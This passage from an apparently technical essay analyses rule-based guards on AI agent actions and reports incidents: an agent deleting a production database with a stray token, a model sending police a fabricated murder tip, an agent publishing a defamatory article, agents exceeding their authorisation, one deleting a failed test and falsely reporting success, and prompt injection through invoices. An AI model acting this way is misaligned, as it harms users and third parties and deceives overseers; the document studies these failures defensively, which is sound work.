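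The third pass was essential. The model turned a clause telling the retail agent to authenticate each customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. When Yu and colleagues switched the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. With the checks on and duplicates merged, 79 proposed airline rules became 10 and 53 proposed retail rules became 5.

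A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. In a trial with a telecom policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over old transcripts, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

Measured against a separate set of hand-written rules, violations fell with the gate from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's changes to records, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. The airline agent made a third as many changes, because the gate refused so many. Its success rate on single attempts was 47.6% with the gate and 39.2% without it, but this difference could be chance. The retail agent's success rate barely changed.

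These percentages cover only the clauses that the hand-written rules encode. The compiler produced no candidate rules from 2 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 4 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. It cannot handle rules about what an agent may say. The policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer agrees. The gate can check that the customer said "yes", but not that the list was adequate. Other clauses only roughly match the fixed conditions. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a block on every use of the flight-changing tool for those bookings, which also stops cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

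Part of the difficulty is that the policy itself is ambiguous. If a customer says "yes" to three announced changes, the text doesn't settle whether that is one confirmation or three. Yu and colleagues require one per change, which gives the airline agent a violation rate of 66.3% without the gate. If one "yes" covers the batch, the rate is 36.8%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that a correct translation into fixed rules would have to agree with the written policy about every decision in every state the system can reach, and that nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous at every level.

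*Sapien* (2026) proposes a more flexible policy language. Its rules can contain placeholders, which expand into generated sub-policies during the task, and plain-language conditions, which a language model evaluates. The placeholders could supply the task context that many coding policies lack. The plain-language conditions let the rules depend on meaning, but the guard then relies on the language model's semantic judgment, which can be wrong.

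### Ordering rules against recorded attacks

A sequencing check also needs a trace that records the earlier step. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) showed what happens when that record is missing. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain type of action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. They then replayed recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o through an existing monitoring program.

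The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%, and 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, where the agent rarely moves money or sends data out, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

The reason is visible in the form of the rules. For payments, the monitor reports a violation when

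(the action moves money) and (no approval came earlier).

In AgentDojo, the user sends the agent one message at the start and cannot respond after that, so the user cannot approve anything. The second condition is therefore always true, and a rule meant to require approval before payments flags every action that moves money. Legitimate banking tasks consist largely of payments, so the rule flags most of them too. In banking, its miss rate and false-block rate add up to about 82%, compared with 100% for a guard that ignores what it sees.

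The problem here is in the recordings. τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, keeps the simulated user in the conversation. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs. A company that logs approvals could therefore expect far fewer false alarms than the banking figure suggests, though the study does not measure how many.

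Better records would not help with every kind of harm. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, the same rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involve leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, which can't be detected from the order of steps.

The banking traces did not contain approvals, so Kekatos and colleagues instead checked whether the payee had appeared earlier in the account's records. Flagging every payment had caught 79.2% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 44.0% of harmless runs. Flagging only payments to unknown payees lowered these rates to 70.0% and 24.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but across 700 such runs by various models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

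This rule relies on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from. Its first version accepted any text that looked like an account record, even if an outsider had written it. When the researchers planted such text, 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged were no longer flagged. They then changed the rule so that a payee counts as known only if the account number came back from the agent's own lookup. After the change, planted text had no effect, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions give identical verdicts on traces without planted text, so a test without such text would not have revealed the weakness. The fix does not help if an attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

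Yu and colleagues tried a similar rule on a running agent, which could pay only people whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. Over 288 attacked banking runs, the share of successful attacks fell from 46.5% without the rule to zero with it. The success rate on harmless tasks also fell, by about eight percentage points. In one case, the rule blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

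In 8 of the 288 runs, however, the agent responded to the attack by paying somebody already in the user's transaction history. The gate allowed these payments because the payee was known. But having dealt with someone before doesn't mean the user wants to pay that person today.

### Effects that never reach the guard

All of these rules can catch a harmful action only if it reaches the guard as a tool call. Coding agents usually have a shell, a tool that runs whatever command it receives. One allowed shell call can start a program that deletes files, opens network connections or starts other programs, all without another tool call for the guard to check.

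*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can lead to an effect, and identifies which of them a guard can check from each of eight positions. Five routes escape every guard placed above the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' access to files and the network. A guard in the kernel can cover nearly all the routes. Tests with real products agreed with this analysis on the four routes tested.

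The specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out, however, that a guard in the kernel receives low-level operations, such as opening a connection or writing to a file. It does not receive the action "send an email", the user's request or the context of the session. The specification therefore treats kernel enforcement as a backstop, good for absolute bans but unable by itself to decide cases that depend on context.

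ActPlane, the system that Zheng and colleagues built after their survey, avoids part of this problem by translating project-level policies into kernel rules before they are needed. Its engine attaches labels to programs, files and connections, and passes them on whenever one influences another. If a program reads a file of passwords, it acquires that file's label, and so does any program it starts. A rule can then block anything with that label from connecting to the network. To enforce "run tests before committing", the engine checks that the tests have succeeded since the last code edit, even when a script makes the commit.

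Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from their survey on 114 runs that broke a rule and 76 that complied. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three guards that work on tool calls (a language-model filter, pattern matching, and a system that tracks information between tools) detected between 34% and 40%. All four systems did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly. When the violation happened inside another program that looked harmless from outside, the three tool-level guards detected almost none.

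Most of the remaining missed violations came from problems in translating policy into rules. After a model revised the rules once, using the violations they had missed, detection rose to 94.7%, but this was measured on the same runs, so it probably overstates how well the revised rules work. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, nearly always because a rule was too broad. When the engine explained which rule the agent had broken and how to comply, the agent corrected itself after 97.7% of detections, compared with 31.4% when the engine only refused.

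Another test used 361 workplace tasks designed to tempt an agent into unsafe actions. Without ActPlane, 106 ended unsafely. With rules that a model wrote from the task descriptions before the agent started, ActPlane stopped 78 of these, but it also fired on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The 28 it missed involved harmful messages, harmful text in files, and changes inside services whose operations the engine did not monitor. More monitoring points could address the changes inside services, but whether a message or file text is harmful depends on what the words mean. In separate speed tests, ActPlane added between 1.9% and 8.4% to running time.

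### The PocketOS deletion

A well-known accident from 2026 would have been much easier to prevent with a fixed rule. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. It lost its production database on 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It searched for another and found a Railway access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also carried permission to delete storage. The agent used it in a single shell command to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway's API did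 not require confirmation.

PocketOS had instructed the model not to take destructive actions, and Cursor's prompt contained similar instructions. These were text for the model to follow and could not block a command. Several kinds of guard could have been in place instead.

| Possible rule | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| The agent may use only approved tools | None, if the shell is an approved tool |
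| At most one deletion per day | None, because a single deletion did the damage |
| Each token works only once | None, if this was the token's first use |
| The token works only for web domains | Blocks it |
| Railway deletes a volume only after the owner approves that deletion | Blocks it |
| The kernel blocks connections to Railway | Blocks it, along with all legitimate use of Railway by the agent |

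The approval rule is a simple sequencing check. It needs no information about why the agent wanted to delete the volume, because the request specified both the operation and the volume. The check must run at Railway's end, or at another point that every deletion passes through, and the owner must give approval through a channel the agent cannot use.

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface that the agent used skipped this delay. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported, and extended the delay to every deletion.

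## Permitted actions that are harmful because of what they mean

A program could have recognised the PocketOS deletion from the request alone, but many harmful tool calls look ordinary. The tool is on the approved list, the earlier steps are complete, the amount is small, and the call is harmful only because of one fact that is missing from the guard's input. The kind of fact varies from case to case.

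| Case | Example | Fact missing from the guard's view |
|---|---|---|
| False or abusive content | Sending a tip to the police | Whether the text is true |
| Action beyond the user's purpose | Deleting an email | What the user asked for |
| Action based on a false belief | Paying a supplier | Who holds the bank account |

### False content: a tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, during an automated test run by Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The tip is an example of one of the four kinds of unintended action described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effect.

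The test had the model make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces the submitted text, in which the model claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page gave no description of the killer.

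Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A program could roughly check for most of the prohibited actions, for example by looking for password fields and card numbers. It could not check for destructive submissions this way, because whether a tip wastes a detective's time depends on whether the tip is true.

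The tip went to spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

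The usual three checks would have done little to stop this tip. A sequencing check could require the model to read a page before submitting anything on it, but the model had already read this page. A limit of one form per website would have allowed the tip, and so would a one-time authorisation for each submission, because the authorisation had not yet been used. A rule requiring a person to approve every form would have applied, but in an automated test with nobody available to give approval, it would have blocked every form.

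A ban would have stopped the tip, but also searches, filters and bookings, which are a large part of what people do on webpages and so of what such a test is for. A narrower rule could block only POST requests, which forms usually use to submit something, and allow GET requests, which forms usually use to fetch information. This would probably have stopped the tip and spared most searches, but it would still have blocked every harmless booking and contact message. Blocking only government websites would block fewer harmless actions, but a rule that recognised those sites by the ending ".gov" would not have blocked the tip page, whose address is PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com.

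Anthropic took a broader step than any of these by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. This rules out every test that needs the live web. A summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic thinks clearer statements of targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic also notes that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so better test instructions would not solve the problem for customers.

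A real witness could send the police the same words, and the police would want to read them. To block only the false version, the guard would need information that the sender had not seen anyone. That information is easy to supply in this test, because a language model browsing webpages cannot have witnessed anything on a Philadelphia street, so any eyewitness account it writes is false. But the guard would first have to identify the text as an eyewitness account, however it is worded, and that requires a semantic judge.

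### Abusive content: the attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers had received so many poor contributions from coding agents that they began requiring any new code to have a human behind it who understood the change. In February 2026, one maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking his character. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) and three later posts.

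The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on a computer and across the internet with little supervision. It proposed a small speed improvement that the project had labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken, so that a new programmer could learn from making it. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to include anyway.

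In a comment on the closed request, the agent linked to its article, complained of "gatekeeping behavior" and accused Shambaugh of hurting matplotlib through prejudice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent later published an apology but left the article up. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its article. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the attack persuaded some readers.

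The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, and to blog often so that they could follow its work without receiving messages. When the agent passed on a comment about one of its proposals, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack article or reading it before publication. After the negative reactions, the operator told the agent to be more professional, and left it running until six days after the attack article appeared.

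The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to back down when it is right. Its only firm rule forbids being obnoxious and leaking private information, and permits everything else. The file never tells the agent to harm anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines were added.

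All of this is hard to verify, because the operator is anonymous and the only independent records come from GitHub, where the agent submitted its code. Shambaugh used those records to reconstruct the agent's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but notes that an operator could also very easily prompt one to do it.

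An execution guard could not have helped settle whether the agent decided on the attack or followed an order, because the agent would have sent GitHub the same requests either way. Several fixed rules could still have affected the article.

| Possible rule | Effect on the article | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each post first | Holds it until the operator has read it | The operator must read every routine post |
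| At most one post per day | None, if it was the day's first | Fewer progress reports |
| Each authorisation works once | None, because the article was a new post | Little |
| No post may name a maintainer | Blocks it | Also blocks thanks and credit to maintainers |
| No public posts | Blocks it | The agent can no longer report its work in public |

The last rule would have caused this operator little inconvenience, because the operator wanted the blog mainly to check on the agent and could have kept it private. It would not have covered comments on code changes, which the agent needed in order to discuss its work with maintainers and which can be just as abusive. The approval rule would have covered both blog posts and comments, but the operator did not want to be asked for approval.

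To block this article but allow an ordinary complaint about a rejected contribution, the guard would have needed a way to determine whether the accusations were fair. Some of the evidence was on GitHub, where the task was labelled for beginners. But a program cannot look up in a data field why Shambaugh reserved the task, or whether an article criticises a decision or attacks a person.

False content can also reach the user without passing through a tool. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then told the user that it had converted the tests. A guard placed between the agent and its tools could have checked the deletion, which was a tool call,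 but it would not have received the false report, which was an ordinary reply to the user.

### Actions beyond the user's purpose

An action can be harmless in content and still exceed what the user asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions, and next time the agent might delete something she needs. The guard receives a valid request to delete an email, which another user might have wanted.

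Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how often agents do this. They describe each task by an authorisation contract

A = (I, C, O),

where I is the user's instruction, C is a list of criteria for completing the task, and O is a list of actions outside the authorisation. A run completes the task if it satisfies at least one criterion in C. It goes beyond the authorisation if the agent performs at least one action in O. The two judgements are independent, so a run can succeed and overstep at once. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but along the way it posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. This definition doesn't require any further harm. It also doesn't count an overstep that the researchers left off the list, so the measured rates may be somewhat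 low.

The contracts come from 44 documented cases, which the researchers expanded into 286 tasks in ten areas such as office work, finance and healthcare. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before acting) and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Every task had a permitted way to finish it. A simulated user answered questions and refused any forbidden proposal, but never volunteered where the limits were.

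Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Both models ran in the same harness at high reasoning effort, so the gap reflects the models and not their setup. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort), although the effect varied by model.

Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Asking may reduce overstepping, but agents that ask may also be more cautious to begin with, or may be working on tasks where the limit is easier to notice. In matched tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), so a test that counts only harmful outcomes would miss many cases of overstepping.

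These rates are for agents without a guard. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions possible to see whether agents would refrain from them, so it is unclear from the 19.2% how many oversteps a permission rule would have blocked. That depends on whether the task and the overstep need the same tool. Suggesting emails to delete requires only reading them, so a guard that granted only read access would block every deletion without interfering with the task. Similarly, a guard could let an agent read a forum but not post to it. But if a user asks an agent to delete last year's drafts and it also deletes this year's, permission to delete files covers both, so the guard would need a rule about which files the agent may delete.

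How the benchmark detects oversteps gives some idea of how far fixed rules could go. For tasks involving files and the command line, ordinary programs compare the final state with the original. A language model has to interpret other actions, even though the researchers have already specified exactly which action is forbidden. A company would have to write such specific rules in advance for each new request, and a standing rule is much less precise. For example, a mail assistant that may never delete anything can't tidy an inbox for a user who wants it to.

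Users cannot reliably catch what the rules miss. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them, including by overstepping their authority. They then surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into material that the agent will read, such as a webpage, an email or an invoice. The language model receives both the user's request and this material as text, and it may follow an instruction in the material as if the user had written it. The attacker doesn't need a password or any permission from the company, because the injected instructions direct the agent to use permissions it already has.

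Suppose the accounts-payable agent is also allowed to email suppliers about their payments. One supplier's invoice contains an instruction to attach the prices that the company pays competing suppliers. The agent is allowed to use the mail tool, the recipient is a genuine supplier, and this is the only email of the day. The guard's rules allow the email, as they would if the purchasing manager had decided to share those prices in a negotiation. The guard lacks information about whose instruction the agent is following, which is what Ray varied in the matched pairs from AgentDojo. Provenance tracking is one way to give the guard this information.

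An injection still can't make the agent skip the approval or exceed the daily ceiling. It can, however, cause harm through the actions the rules permit, and a useful agent is permitted to do a lot.

Agents can also overstep without an attacker. Two of the 14 kinds of pressure in AuthorizationBench are malicious. One is text that directly commands the forbidden action, and the other is text that misleads the agent about what the user has authorised. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious injections and in 23.5% with ordinary pressures. Injection could still be the greater risk in practice, because a real attacker can revise a failed text and try again, and can aim for the most damaging action available. But a defence that only detects hostile instructions would miss the oversteps caused by ordinary pressures, which were more frequent in these tasks.

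### A false belief: paying the wrong account

In the third case, the agent does what it believes the company wants, and the harm comes from a factual mistake. Suppose the accounts-payable agent also updates supplier records. On Monday, a fraudster posing as Harrow Paper, a regular supplier, emails the agent to announce a new bank account. The agent believes the email and updates the record.

On Thursday a genuine $850 invoice arrives from Harrow for paper the company ordered and received. The agent matches it to the purchase order, and a manager approves it after checking the goods and the price. The finance system then issues a token for this invoice and amount, with the payee's details taken from the updated record. The company has paid out $2,100 so far that day.

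| Check | What the guard finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | Match and approval on the invoice's list | pass |
| Ceiling per payment | $850, below $1,000 | pass |
| Daily ceiling | $2,950 with this payment, below $5,000 | pass |
| Replay | Fresh, unused token with matching details | pass |
| Warehouse scan | The goods have arrived | pass |

The guard allows the payment, and $850 goes to the fraudster. The warehouse scan was very effective against invoices for goods that never arrived, but it can't help here because the goods are real. The ceilings limit the loss to $1,000 per payment, but the payment is still wrong. If Harrow really had changed banks, the guard would have received the same information, so its rules must treat the two cases alike.

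The guard could block every payment to a supplier whose bank account has changed since the last payment. Suppose 2% of honest invoices come from suppliers who really have changed banks. The rule would then stop every fraud of this type, but it would also block 20 of every 1,000 honest invoices, which would go unpaid until someone intervened.

The company can do better by having an employee obtain the missing fact. When an account changes, the employee calls the supplier on a telephone number that was on record before the change, then marks the new account as confirmed. The required order for these invoices becomes match → approve → confirm account → pay, which the guard can enforce with an ordinary sequencing check. This adds about 20 calls per 1,000 invoices and some delay. The employee must do the confirming because an agent that accepts the email as genuine would also confirm the account.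 The old telephone number must also be genuine, so the method protects established suppliers better than ones the company has never paid.

This step works whether the email deceived the agent or instructed it. If Monday's email had contained an injected command to change the account, the guard would have blocked Thursday's payment for the same reason, without detecting the attack.

### Whether the missing ingredient is intent

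The term "intent-blind" and Fatmi's argument about identical requests with different purposes both suggest that a guard fails because it doesn't know what an action is for. This is true of several of the cases above. A guard with a correct statement of the user's request could block the deletion of emails that she only wanted suggestions about. It could also block the email with competitors' prices, since nobody at the company asked for that email. The agent's own goal can also matter, because an agent with a harmful goal may respond to a block by trying another harmful action.

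This explanation doesn't cover the payment to the fraudster. The company and the agent both intend to pay Harrow. A guard with complete information about their intentions would still approve the payment, because it has no information about who controls the account. Paying a fraudster is contrary to the company's purpose, but the guard can't detect that without this information.

Real agents also often cause harm without having a harmful goal. Shambaugh quotes the commentator Theahura's observation that nobody had told the matplotlib agent to be malicious, yet it caused real harm. The model that sent the police tip was performing a made-up task on a webpage, and a convincing submission completed that task. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed more serious incidents, in which its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises, and concluded that the models never deviated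 from trying to solve the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

That incident also seems to involve a false belief. But when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. The problem was then the model's willingness to accept harm to finish the task, which Anthropic calls recklessness. Recklessness is a fact about the agent, so it gives some support to looking beyond the action. But it is not a harmful goal, and a judge that asked only whether the action served the assigned exercise would have found that it did.

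Intent is therefore only one of the facts a guard may be missing, and the remedy depends on which fact is missing. A semantic judge that compares each payment with the company's instructions would find nothing wrong with the payment to Harrow's supposed new account, but a telephone call would expose the problem. That kind of check would not help with the deleted emails, because the facts about the mailbox are all correct and only the user's intent is unknown.

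## Harm that builds up from small permitted steps

Paying $850 to a fraudster is harmful by itself, even if the guard cannot detect it. In other cases, each step does little harm and the damage comes from the total. A guard that keeps records can often prevent this by capping the total, provided it counts in the right unit, for the right party and over a long enough period.

The records are essential. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, compared guards with and without them on a simulated payment system with a daily limit of 500. They used 90 generated tasks. In 30, the model tried to pass the limit through several smaller transfers. In another 30, it tried to make one payment of 600, to raise the limit or to raise its own privileges. The last 30 were harmless. Their guard stores the amount sent so far (o), the current limit (ℓ) and the agent's privilege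 level (p), and allows a request only if the resulting state satisfies both

o ≤ ℓ

and

if ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10.

After a transfer of 350, a request for 300 would bring the total to 650, so the guard blocks it. Under the second rule, the agent, whose privilege level is 1, can't raise the limit and then spend more.

| Guard | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks blocked | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
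| Checks each request by itself | 50% with four models, 98% with a fifth | 0% | 0.001 ms |
| Language model as judge | 43% to 100%, depending on the model | 0% to 7% | 15 seconds |
| Keeps a running total | 100% with all five models | 0% | 0.4 ms |

A sixth model produced no valid requests. The guard's perfect score is unsurprising because every attack broke one of its two rules, and Wu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations, not a benchmark. Their guard passes each request to a general-purpose logic solver, but an ordinary counter with two comparisons would give the same verdicts here. The judge's results are more informative because they show that a language model is slow and unreliable at checking a sum.

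### Totals that start again

The accounts-payable guard's daily counter resets at midnight, so the agent could spend $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this if the guard stores the time of each payment. At $5,000 per day, either limit still allows $1.25 million over 250 working days. If the company expects to spend about $750,000 a year, it can add an annual ceiling of, say, $800,000.

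Some guards keep only a few minutes of history. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a guard that gives each request a risk score. It approves requests that score up to 39, refers those that score from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies any that score higher. The score rises by 15 points once the agent has made the same kind of request on the same resource three times in five minutes, and by another 20 once it has made more than ten in one minute. After three denials within ten minutes, the guard temporarily blocks all of the agent's requests.

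Fernandez tested this with 500 transfer requests from one agent, each of which scored 35 points on its own. Under the same scoring rules, a guard with no memory of earlier requests approved all 500, while a guard with that memory approved 2, referred 8 to a person, denied 3 and blocked the remaining 487.

The 500 requests came from a script and all carried the same timestamp, so they all fell within the same time window. If an agent spreads 50 payments evenly over an eight-hour day, they come almost ten minutes apart. No five-minute window contains three of them, so the score never rises. The protocol also counts repetitions, not money. It is therefore useful against an agent stuck in a loop, but detecting a slow loss requires a running total of spending over a longer period.

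Counting too broadly causes false blocks. In an earlier version of the protocol, the one-minute rule counted all of an agent's requests together. Eleven harmless reads of public data raised the score of the agent's next sensitive transfer from 50 to 70, so the guard denied the transfer instead of referring it to a person. Fernandez fixed this by keeping a separate count for each kind of request and resource. As a result, the rule no longer adds up requests spread over many resources. The protocol also counts each agent separately, so it does not add up requests from several agents that share a task.

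### Totals of the wrong quantity

Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads each invoice and enters the amount in the finance system, which issues a token for whatever amount the agent entered. The agent adds a delivery charge that the invoice already includes. It makes 50 payments a day averaging $80, each $20 too high.

The day's total of $4,000 is below the $5,000 daily ceiling. Each payment is far below $1,000, has a match and an approval on record, and comes with a fresh token. The company loses $1,000 a day. The annual ceiling of $800,000 stops the agent on day 200, after the company has lost $200,000. The guard then blocks every payment for the remaining 50 working days of the year, including payments of the correct amount.

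Lowering the daily ceiling is not a good solution either. The correct total would be about $3,000 a day, so the company might set the ceiling at $3,500. The agent would then make 43 payments, overpay by $860 and leave seven invoices unpaid. The ceiling limits spending, while the harm is the difference between what the company pays and what it owes.

The guard can check that difference if it receives the invoice total directly from the supplier, in a form that the agent cannot change. The rule

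amount paid ≤ amount invoiced

blocks the first overpayment. If the supplier itself charges too much, the guard needs the agreed price from the purchase order instead.

Companies often tolerate small differences, such as those from rounding. With a tolerance of $5, the same agent could overpay by $250 a day, or $62,500 a year, without breaking the rule. The guard can prevent this by also capping the monthly total of these differences. A $200 cap would allow 40 overpayments of $5 and block the 41st on the first day.

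There is some evidence that a direct comparison of this kind works better than looking for unusual behaviour. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested both on the same agent runs. A program that recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results caught 60% of the failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. A statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. When the program also checked that the agent had made every required tool call, it caught 96% of the failures.

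### Privacy loss as a running total

A guard can also count the wrong quantity when an agent answers questions about confidential records. Suppose a guard lets a personnel agent give the total salary of any group of at least ten people and answer up to 20 questions a day. Someone asks for the total for all 12 people in the purchasing department, then for the 11 who already worked there last year. The guard permits both questions, but subtracting the second answer from the first gives the newest employee's salary.

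Limiting the number of questions doesn't help, since two are enough. The guard could refuse questions about overlapping groups, but this would block many ordinary comparisons and wouldn't account for what the person already knows from elsewhere.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, provides a quantity that a guard can usefully count. The program that answers the questions adds random noise to each answer. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers. The program is ε-differentially private if

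Pr[answer from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from D′ is in S].

When ε is 0.1, including one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11. So the answer reveals very little about that person, whatever else the reader knows.

The composition rule makes this suitable for a ceiling. If the program gives k answers with privacy losses ε₁, …, εₖ, then all the answers together have a privacy loss of at most

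ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

This holds even if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The guard can therefore keep a running total of privacy loss and block any answer that would push the total over a fixed budget. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per answer, it allows ten answers and blocks the eleventh. Repeating a question to average out the noise also adds to the total, unless the program returns its stored answer, which reveals nothing new.

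The noise makes answers about small groups useless. Suppose no salary exceeds $200,000, so one person can change a total by at most that much. For ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with an average size of $200,000 / 0.1, or $2 million, to the total. This creates an error of about $200 in the average salary of 10,000 employees, but about $167,000 in the average for the 12 people in purchasing. The purchasing average has to be uninformative because an accurate one would reveal too much about individuals.

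Adding up the losses is also quite pessimistic when there are many small ones. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010 that k answers, each with loss ε, have a total loss of at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

if one accepts a small probability δ that the stronger guarantee fails. For 1,000 answers at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives 10. With δ at one in a million, the formula gives about 1.8, so the company can answer many more questions within the same budget.

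Differential privacy is a hyperproperty, so a guard can't check it by watching a single run. But if someone proves in advance how much each type of noisy answer reveals, the guard only has to add up those amounts and enforce a limit on the total. That limit is an ordinary safety property, so the guard can check it on a single run.

Privacy budgets are open to the same mistakes as spending budgets. If the budget resets every month while the underlying records stay the same, the privacy guarantee is twelve times weaker over a year than over a month. Two people with separate budgets can also combine the answers they receive.

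Limits on how much information an agent may reveal still seem to be rare in work on agents. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) list example rules for agents and note which ones they found in related research. They found a spending budget for tool calls but no cap on the number of bits that an output may reveal about a secret, although they consider such a cap a natural extension. A privacy budget also covers only the answers that pass through the noisy program. If the agent can read the salary records directly and write about them in an email, the guard has no proven amount to subtract from the budget for that email.

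### When there is no correct value

Matching payments to invoices works because each invoice has a correct total. Suppose the agent also books courier deliveries, whose prices depend on the route, weight and day. It tends to choose a courier that charges $10 more than a careful buyer would have paid. Every invoice matches its order, and nobody can say what any particular delivery should have cost.

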